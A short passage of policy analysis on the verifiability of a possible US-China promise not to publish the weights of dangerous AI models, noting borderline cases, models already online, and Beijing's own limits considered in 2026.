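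A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be easier to verify than almost any limit on research, because a violation would be public and anyone could download the model and test it. The two sides would still argue over borderline cases, since a user can sometimes bring out a hidden ability with a little more training. Neither side could recall the models already online, so the promise would cover only later and more capable ones. Beijing was already considering its own limits on those models in the summer of 2026, and it could adopt them without conceding anything to Washington.
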